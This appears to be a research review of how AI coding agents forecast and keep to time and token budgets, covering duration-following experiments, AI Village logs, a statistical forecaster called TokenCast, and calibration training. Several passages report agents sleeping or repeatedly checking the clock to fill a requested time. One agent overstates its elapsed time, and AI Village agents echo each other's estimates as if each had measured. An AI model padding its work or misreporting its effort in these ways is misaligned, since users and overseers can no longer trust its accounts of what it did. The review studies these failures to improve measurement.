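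Astra first replied without a number in 29 of its 46 scrubbed trials, which seems reasonable, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable first replied without a number in eight trials. Sol always gave a number when first asked, although its estimates were the worst.

Ordinary sessions contain many time cues. A test program prints that it finished in 2.34 seconds, and a directory listing shows when each file last changed. If an agent lists its files at 21:41 and again at 21:56, it can work out that 15 minutes have passed. Many agents searched their own transcripts for these cues.

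The length of a transcript is also a good clue to how long an agent has worked. In a preliminary study with 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko counted the visible events in each session. On logarithmic scales, these counts had a correlation with true runtime of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, slightly higher than the 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' own reports of how long they had worked. An early report on the project found that the agents' estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with runtime after controlling for transcript length, so the agents probably also used other information.

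### Recall without time cues

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi gave models no time cues. Right after each task, he showed the model the task and its response, and asked how many seconds the response had taken. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. The estimate from the small open model OLMo3-7B was 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but the close match was probably luck, because its estimates were unrelated to how long particular tasks took.

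After doing the work, the models were also no better at saying which of two tasks had taken longer than they had been at predicting it.

On the six small agentic tasks, GPT-5's typical miss factor fell only a little, from about 9 when it estimated before the tasks to 7 when it estimated afterward. GPT-4o's rose from 3.6 to about 13, partly because it said "30 seconds" for work that had lasted ten minutes. The recall prompt contained the model's response, which may not have included the commands it had run. If GPT-4o saw only a short final answer, that could explain its short estimate.

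The agents in AgentTime were newer, but they also made large errors without time cues, so the cues probably explain more of the difference between the two studies than the newer models do. For a record of past runtimes, having the harness log the times is safer than asking the agent.

### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested duration-following on all 222 AgentTime tasks. They added an instruction to work on the task "for a full" number of minutes or hours, and ran each agent three times per task, requesting a different duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the next shorter one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours, though only four tasks had requests above 8.3 hours.

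The agents could check the time, and nothing forced them to stop when the requested time was up. A hidden limit ended a run only when it reached twice the longest time requested for that task, which happened in 41 runs. The results cover 1,991 runs and exclude seven in which Fable refused the task.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
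| Ended earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical miss factor | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The within-task slope measures how strongly runtime grows with the requested time on the same task. Pooling all the tasks gives Fable a slope of 0.59, which makes it look much more responsive than it is. The researchers asked for more time on longer tasks, so even an agent that ignored every request would have worked longer when asked for more time.

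Astra's misses were mostly small. Of the 247 runs that missed, 226 were late, and 167 of those were on a task's shortest request, with a median runtime of 1.15 times the requested time. For a 75-second request, that is 11 seconds late. The 5% margin allows less than four seconds, and a single step can easily take longer than that. Sol was also late on 91% of the shortest requests, but it was on time for 64% of the longest.

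Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. On the shortest requests, it worked longer than requested 79% of the time, with a median of 1.8 times the requested time. On the longest, it stopped early 89% of the time, with a median of 0.3 times. The requested time affected how long it worked much more on open-ended tasks, such as improving an algorithm's score. Its within-task slope was 0.77 on the five benchmarks of this kind and 0.16 on the other 13. On one algorithm problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

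Fable's early stops and its overruns seem to have different causes. When asked to spend 20 minutes on a science question, it sometimes answered after about 30 seconds. It had a clock and could have continued, so it had probably decided that the work was done. Many users would prefer that to waiting the full 20 minutes. The overruns look more like a failure to keep track of time. Fable does most of its thinking before it first checks the clock, then counts the requested time from that reading. In one run, when asked to spend 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

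### Swapping the harnesses

Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two agents in Codex, so the harness could have caused some of the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 exam questions and 16 agentic tasks. They compared 98 runs of each model in its usual harness with 98 in the other.

| | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, within-task slope | 0.07 | 0.23 |
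| GPT-6 Astra, within-task slope | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Fable 5.1, ended within 5% of the request | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ended within 5% of the request | 27% | 61% |

How strongly runtime follows the requested time depends much more on the model than on the harness. Astra's slope is about 0.7 higher than Fable's in either harness, while moving a model from Claude Code to Codex raises its slope by only about 0.15.

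The fall in Astra's on-time rate from 61% to 27% is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the different provider used for the swapped runs. Astra's steps there took a median of 25 seconds each, so it had little chance of ending a 75-second run on time. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through the new provider, 7 were on time, compared with 12 before.

Fable also wrote more in Codex than in Claude Code, with a median of 1.6 times as many output tokens on the same exam question. The extra work didn't improve its answers. It got 43 of 54 runs right in Codex and 48 in Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance.

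### What agents do with the extra time

An agent can end a run on time without working the whole time, for example by running a command that makes the computer wait. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read transcripts of on-time runs to see what the agents did near the end. They counted an agent as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was still running.

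By this rule, Astra was still working in 11 of 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks. In 24 others it rechecked earlier work, and in the remaining 14 it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. All four of Fable's on-time runs passed the test, but on one exam question it had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept calling the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed. These samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks. Rechecking can be useful, since it sometimes finds mistakes.

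More time rarely improved the result. When the requested time went from a task's shortest to its longest, usually 16 times as long, the score stayed the same on 62% to 64% of tasks, rose on 23% to 25%, and fell on the remaining 12% to 15%. Extra time should seldom make work worse, so most of the falls were probably due to chance differences between runs. Chance should produce about as many rises as falls, so the extra time may have helped on only about a tenth of tasks.

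Astra also did not improve on a larger share of tasks than Fable, even though it worked 12 times longer on the longest requests and Fable worked only about twice as long. The extra time clearly helped on some tasks. In one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

### Good timekeeping without good forecasts

Astra typically misses a requested duration by a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts of its natural runtime on the same 222 tasks are off by a factor of 2.9. An agent only has to check a clock and keep busy or wait until the requested time is up, but to forecast its natural runtime it must predict when it will consider the work finished.

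Fable is the worst of the three at following requests but has the lowest typical miss factor for forecasts, at 2.6. With only three agents, this may be a coincidence, but the results are no reason to expect that an agent that keeps time well will also forecast well.

A user who cares mainly about when the date filter will be ready can ask Astra to work for 20 minutes, which gives a more reliable finishing time than asking how long the task will take. However, Astra may spend the remaining time on unnecessary checking if the filter needs only eight minutes, or leave the work unfinished if it needs 50.

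### Agents in everyday use

Evidence from everyday use is much weaker than evidence from these experiments, because nobody controls the tasks or decides in advance which cases to count. The largest collection comes from the AI Village, a public project in which agents pursue shared goals for weeks. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how each agent has its own computer and talks with the others in a group chat. According to the AI Village blog, the agents run for 20 hours a week, and people usually send them only a few messages in that time.

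The early AgentTime report includes a short analysis of the Village's logs. When timestamps were present, the agents reported their working time accurately. Across 6,070 pauses that the agents chose to take, the typical gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled. This fits the experiments, since waiting produces almost no text that an agent could use to judge the time.

The agents also seem to copy each other. After one agent gave an estimate, the next agent's guess was within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one incident, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third repeated it. This error was small, and copying can be sensible if the first agent has read a clock, but someone who sees three agents agree may think each measured the time separately. The analysis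 doesn't explain how the matched cases were chosen, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Why can't agents tell the time?*, the programmer Cockayne (2026) describes three sessions in which an agent had a fixed time to work. In the first, the agent wrote that it had used about 50 of its 90 minutes when only about four had passed. In the second, it had two hours for a research question and delivered its report after 28 minutes. In the third, it also had two hours, but it began by writing down the time, 08:43. It finished at about 09:10 and correctly reported how long it had taken.

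Cockayne suspects that agents estimate the time for each step of a plan and later add up those estimates instead of checking a clock. That would explain the 50 minutes, a plausible time for a person to do the same work. But an agent can also stop early when it knows how long it has worked, as Fable did on the science questions. The agent in the third session knew the time and still stopped after less than a quarter of its two hours.

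Cockayne then wrote an add-on for Claude Code that shows the agent the elapsed time and blocks it from finishing before 80% of the allotted time has passed, unless it records a good reason. In its first real use, the agent tried to finish a ten-minute session within the first minute. The add-on stops these early exits, but agents may still spend the remaining time on work that adds nothing.

Three sessions from one programmer can't show how common such errors are, especially when they come from an article about agents that can't tell the time. The harness also affects which estimates users see. A copy of Claude Code's instructions, published online as *Claude Code System Prompt*, includes a rule to plan without time estimates. Users of a version with this rule would probably see fewer bad estimates, even if the model were no better at estimating.

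The companies that run these agents have far more data, but they have published data on runtimes rather than on agents' estimates of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least about 45 minutes in January 2026. It also attributes 17% of user interruptions to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much.

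At OpenAI, the median employee's Codex agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). For the most active 1% of employees, the total was at least about 71 hours each, which is possible because they run several agents at once. Someone supervising that many agents can't watch each one, so they depend more on the times the agents report.

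Both companies could compare the durations agents state in their messages with the times in their own logs, but they would have to leave out the time agents spend waiting for people. In the developers' sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, the median wait for a user's next message was about 86 seconds, though one wait in ten lasted longer than about 15 minutes, and the longest was about 31 days. An agent that subtracts the first timestamp from the current time counts these waits as work. If it spends 15 minutes on the date filter and the user asks an hour later how long that took, it will answer 75 minutes.

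## Attempts to improve agents' forecasts

Most methods for improving human estimates depend on records of past work, which software companies rarely keep. An agent's harness, however, can automatically log every forecast, duration, cost and outcome. Researchers have used such logs to build programs that forecast for the agent and to train agents to forecast better. These efforts have improved forecasts of token use made during a run and small agents' forecasts of success, but they have done little to improve forecasts of a task's cost made before it starts.

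### Learning from past runs

TokenCast, which Ouyang and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the outside view to an agent's token use. It is a set of statistical models trained on 11,712 recorded runs of six language models on 240 tasks. In nearly half the runs, the agents tried to resolve software issues. In the others, they answered questions by searching, reasoning or reading long documents.

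Before a run, TokenCast bases its forecast on the wording of the task and the length of the first request. After each step, it also uses information from the run, such as the tokens spent, test results, and the number of items left on the agent's to-do list. In one run, GPT-5.4 repaired a bug in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. TokenCast first forecast 195,000 tokens. It raised this to 282,000 when a software incompatibility stopped the agent from checking its repair, and lowered it to 252,000 when the agent got around the problem. The run used 243,000 tokens.

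TokenCast makes one forecast of all the remaining tokens, and another by dividing the rest of the run into two stretches. For each stretch, it estimates the number of steps n, the text g that the stretch adds to the session, and the tokens b that the stretch uses beyond re-reading the text it started with. If the session contains L tokens at the start, the two stretches together use

(n₁ + n₂) · L + b₁ + b₂ + n₂ · g₁.

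The last term is the number of tokens the agent re-reads in the second stretch because the first stretch added them. In the first 40 steps of the 80-step run of the date filter, the agent reads 1.96 million tokens and adds 80,000 to the session. It would read another 1.96 million in the last 40 steps if they began with a fresh session, but it also has to re-read the 80,000 added tokens at each of those steps, which adds 3.2 million. The total is 7.12 million. Someone who estimated the two halves separately and added them would get only 3.92 million.

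### Before and during a run

Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with the agent's own forecast and with three methods adapted from predicting the length of a single response. For each of the 24 combinations of model and task set, they compared TokenCast with the most accurate of these alternatives. Before the run, TokenCast's average error was 2.2% higher. After each completed step, its error for the remaining tokens was 27.8% lower. While the model was still writing a step, TokenCast's error for that step was 30.4% lower, but this matters less to users because errors for a single step are usually under 200 tokens.

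The best rival is a demanding standard because it could be a different method each time. The next table compares TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts alone. It shows the average error over the 24 combinations, relative to always guessing the median of past runs.

| Forecast | Before the run | After each step |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent's own forecast | 0.79 | 0.91 |
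| TokenCast | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Using the median of past runs as the forecast is a pure outside view, because it ignores everything about the particular task. The agents' own forecasts before the run were more accurate than this median in all 24 combinations, so ignoring the task's details would have made their forecasts worse. However, the median was taken over a broad reference class, every training task from the same benchmark. A median of past runs on issues from the same software project might have done better.

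During the run, the agents' forecasts were only 9% better than a constant guess that didn't depend on how far the run had got. Similarly, in BAGEN, seeing more of a run did not reliably help models forecast the rest. TokenCast's average error was 35% lower than the agents', but it had learned from past runs, while the agents had only the current one. Three of the six models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and might have forecast better with more reasoning.

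Asking an agent for repeated forecasts also uses a lot of tokens. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 under seven token budgets and stopped a run when its forecast total token use exceeded the budget.

| Rule for stopping | Tokens per run, including forecasts | Runs that reached their recorded end |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the budget is spent | 215,000 | 60% |
| Stop on TokenCast's forecast | 173,000 | 60% |
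| Stop on the agent's own forecast | 300,000 | 44% |

The agent spent 166,000 of its 300,000 tokens on forecasting, more than it spent on the work. TokenCast forecasts without a language model and takes about 33 milliseconds to make all its forecasts for a typical run. The replay counted a run as finished if it reached its recorded end, even if the agent had not solved the issue.

### Ranges calculated from past runs

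TokenCast also gives ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. It predicts a low and a high figure, then widens the range based on how far outcomes fell outside earlier ranges on tasks set aside for this purpose. Ouyang and colleagues compared these ranges with GPT-5.4's own on 48 tasks that the agent had done many times.

| | TokenCast | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the run | 82.0% | 52.7% |
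| Average width before the run, in tokens | 752,500 | 354,300 |
| Coverage after each step | 91.2% | 77.0% |
| Average width after each step, in tokens | 379,100 | 232,000 |

The ranges TokenCast predicted before the run were about twice as wide as GPT-5.4's, which helps explain why they contained more of the outcomes. TokenCast still did better on a standard score that adds a range's width to a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. It scored 1.5 million and GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 million, where lower is better.

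Jørgensen and Sjøberg's experiment with software professionals had a very similar result. The calculated ranges were also about twice as wide as the professionals' own and contained more of the outcomes. In both experiments, only the calculated ranges were corrected using past results. Using past results to widen the agent's own ranges would be simpler than building TokenCast and might bring much of the same improvement.

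### When past runs are a poor guide

The outside view works only if the past tasks resemble the new one. When Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on runs in one harness and tested it on runs in another, its forecasts made before a run had 4% more error than guessing the median. When they trained it on runs from the test harness, its forecasts had 17% less error than guessing the median.

They also tested it on new kinds of task, using recorded runs of assistant work from ten areas. Without any examples from the new area, its error during a run was 47% higher than the agent's own. With ten tasks from that area to learn from, its error was 9% lower than the agent's, and with 20 it was 15% lower. A team giving its agent a new kind of work would therefore do better to rely on the agent's own forecasts until it has recorded about ten tasks of that kind.

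TokenCast generalized better to longer tasks. When it was trained only on shorter software tasks, its forecasts for the longest fifth were still 12% better than the agent's own before the run and 27% better during it.

All these results are for forecasts of token use. A similar program for forecasting minutes would also have to predict how long tools take and how busy the server will be, and server load is unrelated to the task.

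### Giving the agent more information

An agent could also study the task more closely before forecasting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on ProgramBench by asking Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast their runtimes from three amounts of information: the task prompt alone, the prompt with the program's documentation, and both of these with a sandbox the agent could explore with tools. They asked for each forecast three times.

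More information did not reliably reduce either model's error. It made Sol's forecasts systematically longer, although Sol usually overestimates already. Irrelevant facts in a specification also lengthened software professionals' estimates. Each feature listed in documentation may suggest more work, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is why Sol's forecasts grew.

Documentation could hardly have improved Sol's forecasts, because Sol's runtimes barely depended on the program. Sol needed to predict when it would stop, and no documentation could have contained that information. The result for Opus 5 is more informative because its runtimes did vary with the program.

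Exploring also costs money, and for some agents that Bai and colleagues tested, it made the forecast more expensive than the task.

### Splitting the task into stages

Bai and colleagues had agents forecast their token use stage by stage. Ouyang and colleagues adapted the same prompt to get the agents' own forecasts for their comparison. Neither study reports how well the same agents forecast with a single estimate for the whole task, so neither shows whether forecasting by stage helps.

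Splitting doesn't remove the bias in token forecasts, because the forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected were still too low. In a pilot for BAGEN, Lin and colleagues asked five models for a single total at the start of a task, and these forecasts were also too low more often than too high. The re-reading term in TokenCast's formula suggests one reason why splitting could make forecasts worse. An agent that estimates each stage as if it began with a fresh session leaves out the tokens used to re-read text carried over from earlier stages.

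TokenCast compares forecasting a whole run with forecasting it in two parts, though its forecasts are statistical rather than an agent's. On software issues with GPT-5.4, before a run began, the whole-run forecast had an error of 0.82 relative to the median of past runs, and the two-part forecast had an error of 0.87. Splitting the forecast helped only once the program had data from some completed steps, when the errors were 0.72 for the whole and 0.66 for the parts.

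The evidence therefore doesn't support advising users to have the agent list its steps and add up the minutes. Doing so may also make duration estimates worse. Splitting a task into steps, when it affects people's estimates at all, lengthens them, and most agents' estimates of minutes are already too long.

### Dividing by the usual error

If an agent's forecasts are usually three times too long, a user can simply divide them by three. The AgentTime results for Sol show how much this might help. Sol's bias factor was about 3 and its typical miss factor was 3.8. Assume that the errors are log-normal, so that the logarithm of forecast divided by runtime follows a normal distribution. The calculation then has three steps:

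1. The logarithms have a mean of ln 3 = 1.10, and their average size, ignoring sign, is ln 3.8 = 1.34. A normal distribution with these two properties has a standard deviation of about 1.20.
2. Dividing every forecast by 3 moves the mean to zero and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.
3. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.96. The new typical miss factor is e^0.96, or about 2.6.

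The same calculation for the other two agents shows much smaller gains.

| Agent | Bias factor | Typical miss factor | Miss factor after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

As with Astra and Fable, removing the bias from the forecasts of the students in Buehler's study hardly changed their typical error, because most of it was scatter. Removing bias reduces Sol's typical error more because bias makes up so much of it.

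These figures only illustrate the correction, because the calculation estimates the bias from the same 222 tasks whose forecasts it corrects. A test would estimate the bias from some tasks and correct the forecasts for others. With 222 tasks, the two methods should give similar results, but most users have far fewer tasks. If Sol's errors have the spread calculated above, a bias estimated from 20 past tasks will be off by more than a factor of 1.3 about one time in three. With five past tasks, it will be off by more than a factor of 1.7 equally often.

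The bias can also change. Moving to another harness made Fable's runs much longer, which would make an old correction badly wrong. In an earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, forecasts for longer tasks were closer to the actual runtimes, so dividing every forecast by three could turn mild overestimates for long tasks into underestimates. Separate corrections for short and long tasks would be safer, if there are enough records.

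Even a perfect correction for bias leaves a lot of uncertainty. If Sol forecasts 15 minutes for the date filter, the corrected forecast is 5 minutes, with an 80% range of about 1 to 23 minutes.

### Training a model to forecast the rest of a run

Feedback after each task improved the ranges people gave, but feedback within a session mostly made agents more cautious without teaching them which tasks they would fail. Training changes the model itself, so it can use far more feedback.

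Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to forecast the rest of a run on the Sokoban puzzle. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce correct answers taken from recorded runs. They then used reinforcement learning, which favoured the model's own forecasts when they scored well.

Fine-tuning alone raised the model's accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn the right format for its answers. The initial 25.5% does suggest a formatting problem, since random guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The 90% is harder to interpret without knowing how many of the runs failed. In the main experiment, a much larger Qwen model failed 93% of its Sokoban runs, so a forecaster that always answered "impossible" would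 have been right about nearly all of those runs.

The model's ranges for the number of tokens remaining improved less. Before training, they contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, coverage reached 47%, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28%. The model could not combine good coverage with useful precision. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, coverage rose above 90%, but the middle of the range was off by 170%.

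The results also depended heavily on the task. The table gives the same model's results after both kinds of training in the other three environments.

| Environment | Correct about whether the run can succeed | Coverage of ranges | Typical error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (spending) | 84.6% | 78.5% | 16.1% |
| Search-R1 | 56.2% | 56.7% | 8.8% |
| SWE-bench | 28.9% | 0% | No ranges to score |

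Warehouse is probably the easiest to forecast because every run has the same length. The training failed on SWE-bench, the benchmark most similar to a task like adding a date filter. The model gave its answer there in the required format only 52.8% of the time. It has seven billion parameters, which may be too few to follow a long software session, so a larger model could do much better.

Reinforcement learning also worked only after fine-tuning. Without that step, it produced a model that called every run impossible or gave invalid answers. Skills learned on one task carried over poorly to another. Models that Lin and colleagues trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their score. Like TokenCast, a trained forecaster needs examples of the kind of work it will forecast.

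### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara trained the same small model to state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. It worked in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Each attempt ended in success or failure, and this outcome served as the correct answer for every step of the attempt. For a stated confidence c and an outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the usual reward was

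1 − (c − Y)².

With this reward, an agent does best on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% earns an average reward of 0.84, while stating 80% earns 0.48. The exact formula made little difference. On WebShop, six different formulas for the confidence reward gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training on the task alone gave 0.56.

In the first experiments, the model learned from recorded runs. The table compares its confidence with estimates from a simple formula based only on the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output.

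| AUROC over all steps | Untrained | Trained | Step count and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The formula beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. Failing attempts tend to go on longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failing attempt, and a forecaster can learn this without understanding the task. But the trained agent's confidence still helped distinguish successful attempts from failing ones after Hathidara controlled for step count and output length. Its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5.

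The best comparison is at the start of an attempt, when the number of steps gives almost no information. In further experiments, the agent learned from its own new attempts at ALFWorld tasks, using four versions of the reward.

| AUROC on ALFWorld | First step | First three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step count alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Untrained agent | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Agent trained only to use the right format | 0.57 | 0.71 |
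| Agents trained on outcomes | 0.64–0.70 | 0.74–0.79 |

Over whole attempts, step count alone still predicted success at least as well as every trained agent. But training improved forecasts early in an attempt, when a warning is most useful to a user who wants to avoid wasting money. Among the 10% of early steps where the agents were most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. The agents still solved about a fifth of the tasks, so training them to forecast didn't make them worse at the tasks themselves.

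Hathidara also separated two skills that these figures combine: recognizing which tasks an agent will fail, and telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. On ALFWorld, training improved only the first skill. On TextWorld, it also improved the second, but only in the early steps. This kind of training may therefore be more useful for choosing which tasks to give an agent than for deciding when to abandon an attempt.

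Calibration improved a great deal, in large part because the agent learned that it usually fails. Its average confidence on ALFWorld fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of its steps that belonged to successful attempts.

The same method could in principle train agents to forecast how many minutes a task will take, because every run also has a true duration, but Hathidara tested only forecasts of success. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents might learn how long tools typically take from training data with timestamped tool calls, but they didn't test this.

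### Anchors, risks and combined estimates

The best protection against anchoring in people is to hide misleading numbers. Anchoring may well affect agents too, since those in the AI Village seemed to copy each other's time estimates. But hiding a number doesn't always help. When Bai and colleagues removed the worked example from their prompt, the agents that still made forecasts underestimated even more. That example was realistic, so the result is only weak evidence about hiding misleading numbers. Researchers could test this directly by telling some randomly chosen sessions that the customer expects the date filter to take five minutes, telling others five hours, and comparing the forecasts.

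Looking for problems seems to affect agents and people differently. Developers who listed more risks before a project tended to be more optimistic, while agents that looked for bugs in a patch became less overconfident. The two methods are not equivalent, because the agents were examining completed work.

Averaging several forecasts from one model would probably improve them little. When Anthropic had Claude estimate how long software tasks took people, its answers to reworded versions of the same question correlated at about 0.9 with each other and 0.46 with the actual times. If the differences between its answers are random, averaging any number of them would raise the correlation with actual times only to about 0.49. Averaging forecasts from different models could remove more error, but not the overestimation that the three agents in AgentTime share.

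Combining forecasts made in different ways looks more promising. For forecasts made during a run, averaging TokenCast's whole-run forecast with its two-part forecast lowered the error to 0.64, from 0.72 and 0.66 separately. The gain was tiny for forecasts made before a run. At that stage, TokenCast and the agents themselves were about equally accurate and used different information, so combining their forecasts might beat either one.

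### Which methods transfer

In the table, "open" means that the agent experiments described here do not settle whether the method works.

| Method | Result for people | Result for agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from similar past tasks | Removed bias when people linked the past to the forecast, but typical error stayed the same | Before a run, no better than the agent's own token forecast; during a run, 35% less error | Transfers during a run, but not clearly before it |
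| Ranges from past errors | 82% coverage instead of 68%, at about twice the width | 82% coverage instead of 53%, at about twice the width | Transfers |
| Dividing by the usual bias | Removing bias left typical error unchanged | Calculated gain for Sol, from a miss factor of 3.8 to 2.6; almost none for Fable and Astra | Open, but promising for agents with a large bias |
| More detail about the task | Irrelevant details raised estimates | No reliable gain, and longer forecasts from Sol | Does not help |
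| Splitting into stages | Longer estimates in some experiments, no effect in others | Token forecasts still too low; no comparison with unsplit forecasts | Open |
| Feedback on results | Coverage rose from 64% to 81% over 30 tasks | Within a session, more caution but little better judgment; through training, better forecasts of success and mixed results for ranges | Transfers through training, on tasks like those in the training |
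| Looking for problems | Listing more risks tended to increase optimism | Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence | Different method, better result |
| Hiding misleading numbers | The most reliable protection against anchoring | Removing a realistic example made token forecasts worse | Open |
| Combining estimates | Removes individual errors but not shared optimism | Averaging two statistical forecasts helped during a run | Open for agents' own forecasts |

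## How to test an agent's forecasts

Several methods for improving agents' forecasts remain untested because nobody has run the right comparison. A test that could settle such questions might go as follows:

1. Before collecting any forecasts, the researcher fixes the tasks, the grading rules and the analysis.
2. In a fresh session, the agent reads the task and gives its median forecast of when it will stop working, a range it is 80% sure of, and its chance of having a correct result within each of several stated times.
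3. The agent does the task in another fresh session that contains no trace of the forecast, while an outside clock runs.
4. The harness logs the details of every run, including the model version and the writing speed.
5. The agent does some of the tasks at least twice.
6. The researcher scores every run, including the failures, and scores some simple baselines on the same tasks.

Choosing the analysis before seeing the results stops researchers from picking the version that gives the clearest result. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. The researchers had decided beforehand that two conditions must both hold to count as evidence that agents can't tell whether their work will hold up. Forecasts had to be too high on average, and agents had to expect less than half of the drop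 in score from the visible cases to the hidden ones. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points. But agents expected 27% of the drop on one group of tasks and 55% on another, so only the first group met the second condition. Without the rule, the researchers could easily have reported only that group.

### Keeping the forecast out of the work

An agent that keeps time as well as GPT-6 Astra could stretch its work to match its forecast. Running the forecast and the task in separate sessions prevents this, as long as the researcher deletes any notes or half-finished code from the forecasting session.

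A researcher can get a forecast from halfway through a run by asking for it on a replay of the recorded run, as Lin and colleagues did, but not by starting a fresh session.

Users usually ask for an estimate in the session where the agent will do the work, so it's also worth measuring how much asking changes the work. A researcher could run each task twice and ask for an estimate in only one run. If runtimes vary between runs about as much as token costs do, 50 tasks would be enough to measure the average effect on runtime to within about 15%.

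### What to log

A forecast in minutes applies to a particular model in a particular setup. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 35 of Fable 5.1's runs on exam questions through a different provider and changed nothing else. Fable then typically missed the requested duration by a factor of 2.95 instead of 3.78, a drop about as large as the one they saw when they changed its harness. Without a record of the provider, someone comparing the two sets of runs might have thought the model had improved.

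The log should therefore include the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the harness and its version, the provider and the date. Ouyang and colleagues named dated versions of two of their models, so others can repeat those runs while those versions are available.

The log should also divide each run's time into writing, running tools and waiting, and record how many tokens the agent wrote. If the agent forecasts 15 minutes and the run takes 30, these figures show whether the agent wrote twice as much as usual or the server was slow. The log should also record whether the agent used subagents, which are extra copies of a model that work on parts of the task. Astra used them in 12 of its 44 agentic runs in Claude Code. When subagents work at the same time, a run's tokens can double while its duration hardly changes.

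### Repeated runs and the noise floor

The same agent can take different amounts of time on the same task, so even a perfect forecaster will miss. The noise floor is the typical miss factor of a forecaster who knows everything about the task and the agent except how chance will turn out. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times and found that the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If costs are log-normally distributed, this is enough to calculate the floor:

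1. The logarithms of the four costs are draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gap between the largest and smallest of four such draws averages 2.06σ.
2. A factor of 2 is a gap of ln 2 = 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, so σ is 0.69/2.06, or about 0.34.
3. The best single forecast is the median cost. Its average error on the logarithmic scale, ignoring sign, is σ√(2/π), or about 0.27.
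4. The noise floor is therefore e^0.27, or about 1.3.

Smékal's runs of another model gave nearly the same floor, 1.26, though it is probably higher for expensive tasks.

This floor of 1.3 applies to tokens. Time needs a separate floor, which could be higher or lower. It could be higher because busy servers and slow tools add variation in time without adding tokens. But it could be lower because total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a few extra steps can increase tokens by a larger factor than time.

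Two runs per task are enough to estimate the floor. If run times are log-normal, the floor is the typical factor between two runs of a task, raised to the power 0.71. For example, if two runs typically differ by a factor of 1.5, the floor is about 1.33. Pairs of runs on 50 tasks would estimate σ with a standard error of about 10%. The remaining tasks need only one run each, because you usually learn more about an agent's forecasts from a new task than from repeating an old one.

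The floor shows how much of a forecaster's error is avoidable. Fable's forecasts of its natural runtime have a typical miss factor of 2.6. If its floor for time were also 1.3, chance would explain less than a tenth of the variance in its errors. Chance also lowers the slope of even the best possible forecaster, and estimating σ from repeated runs shows by how much.

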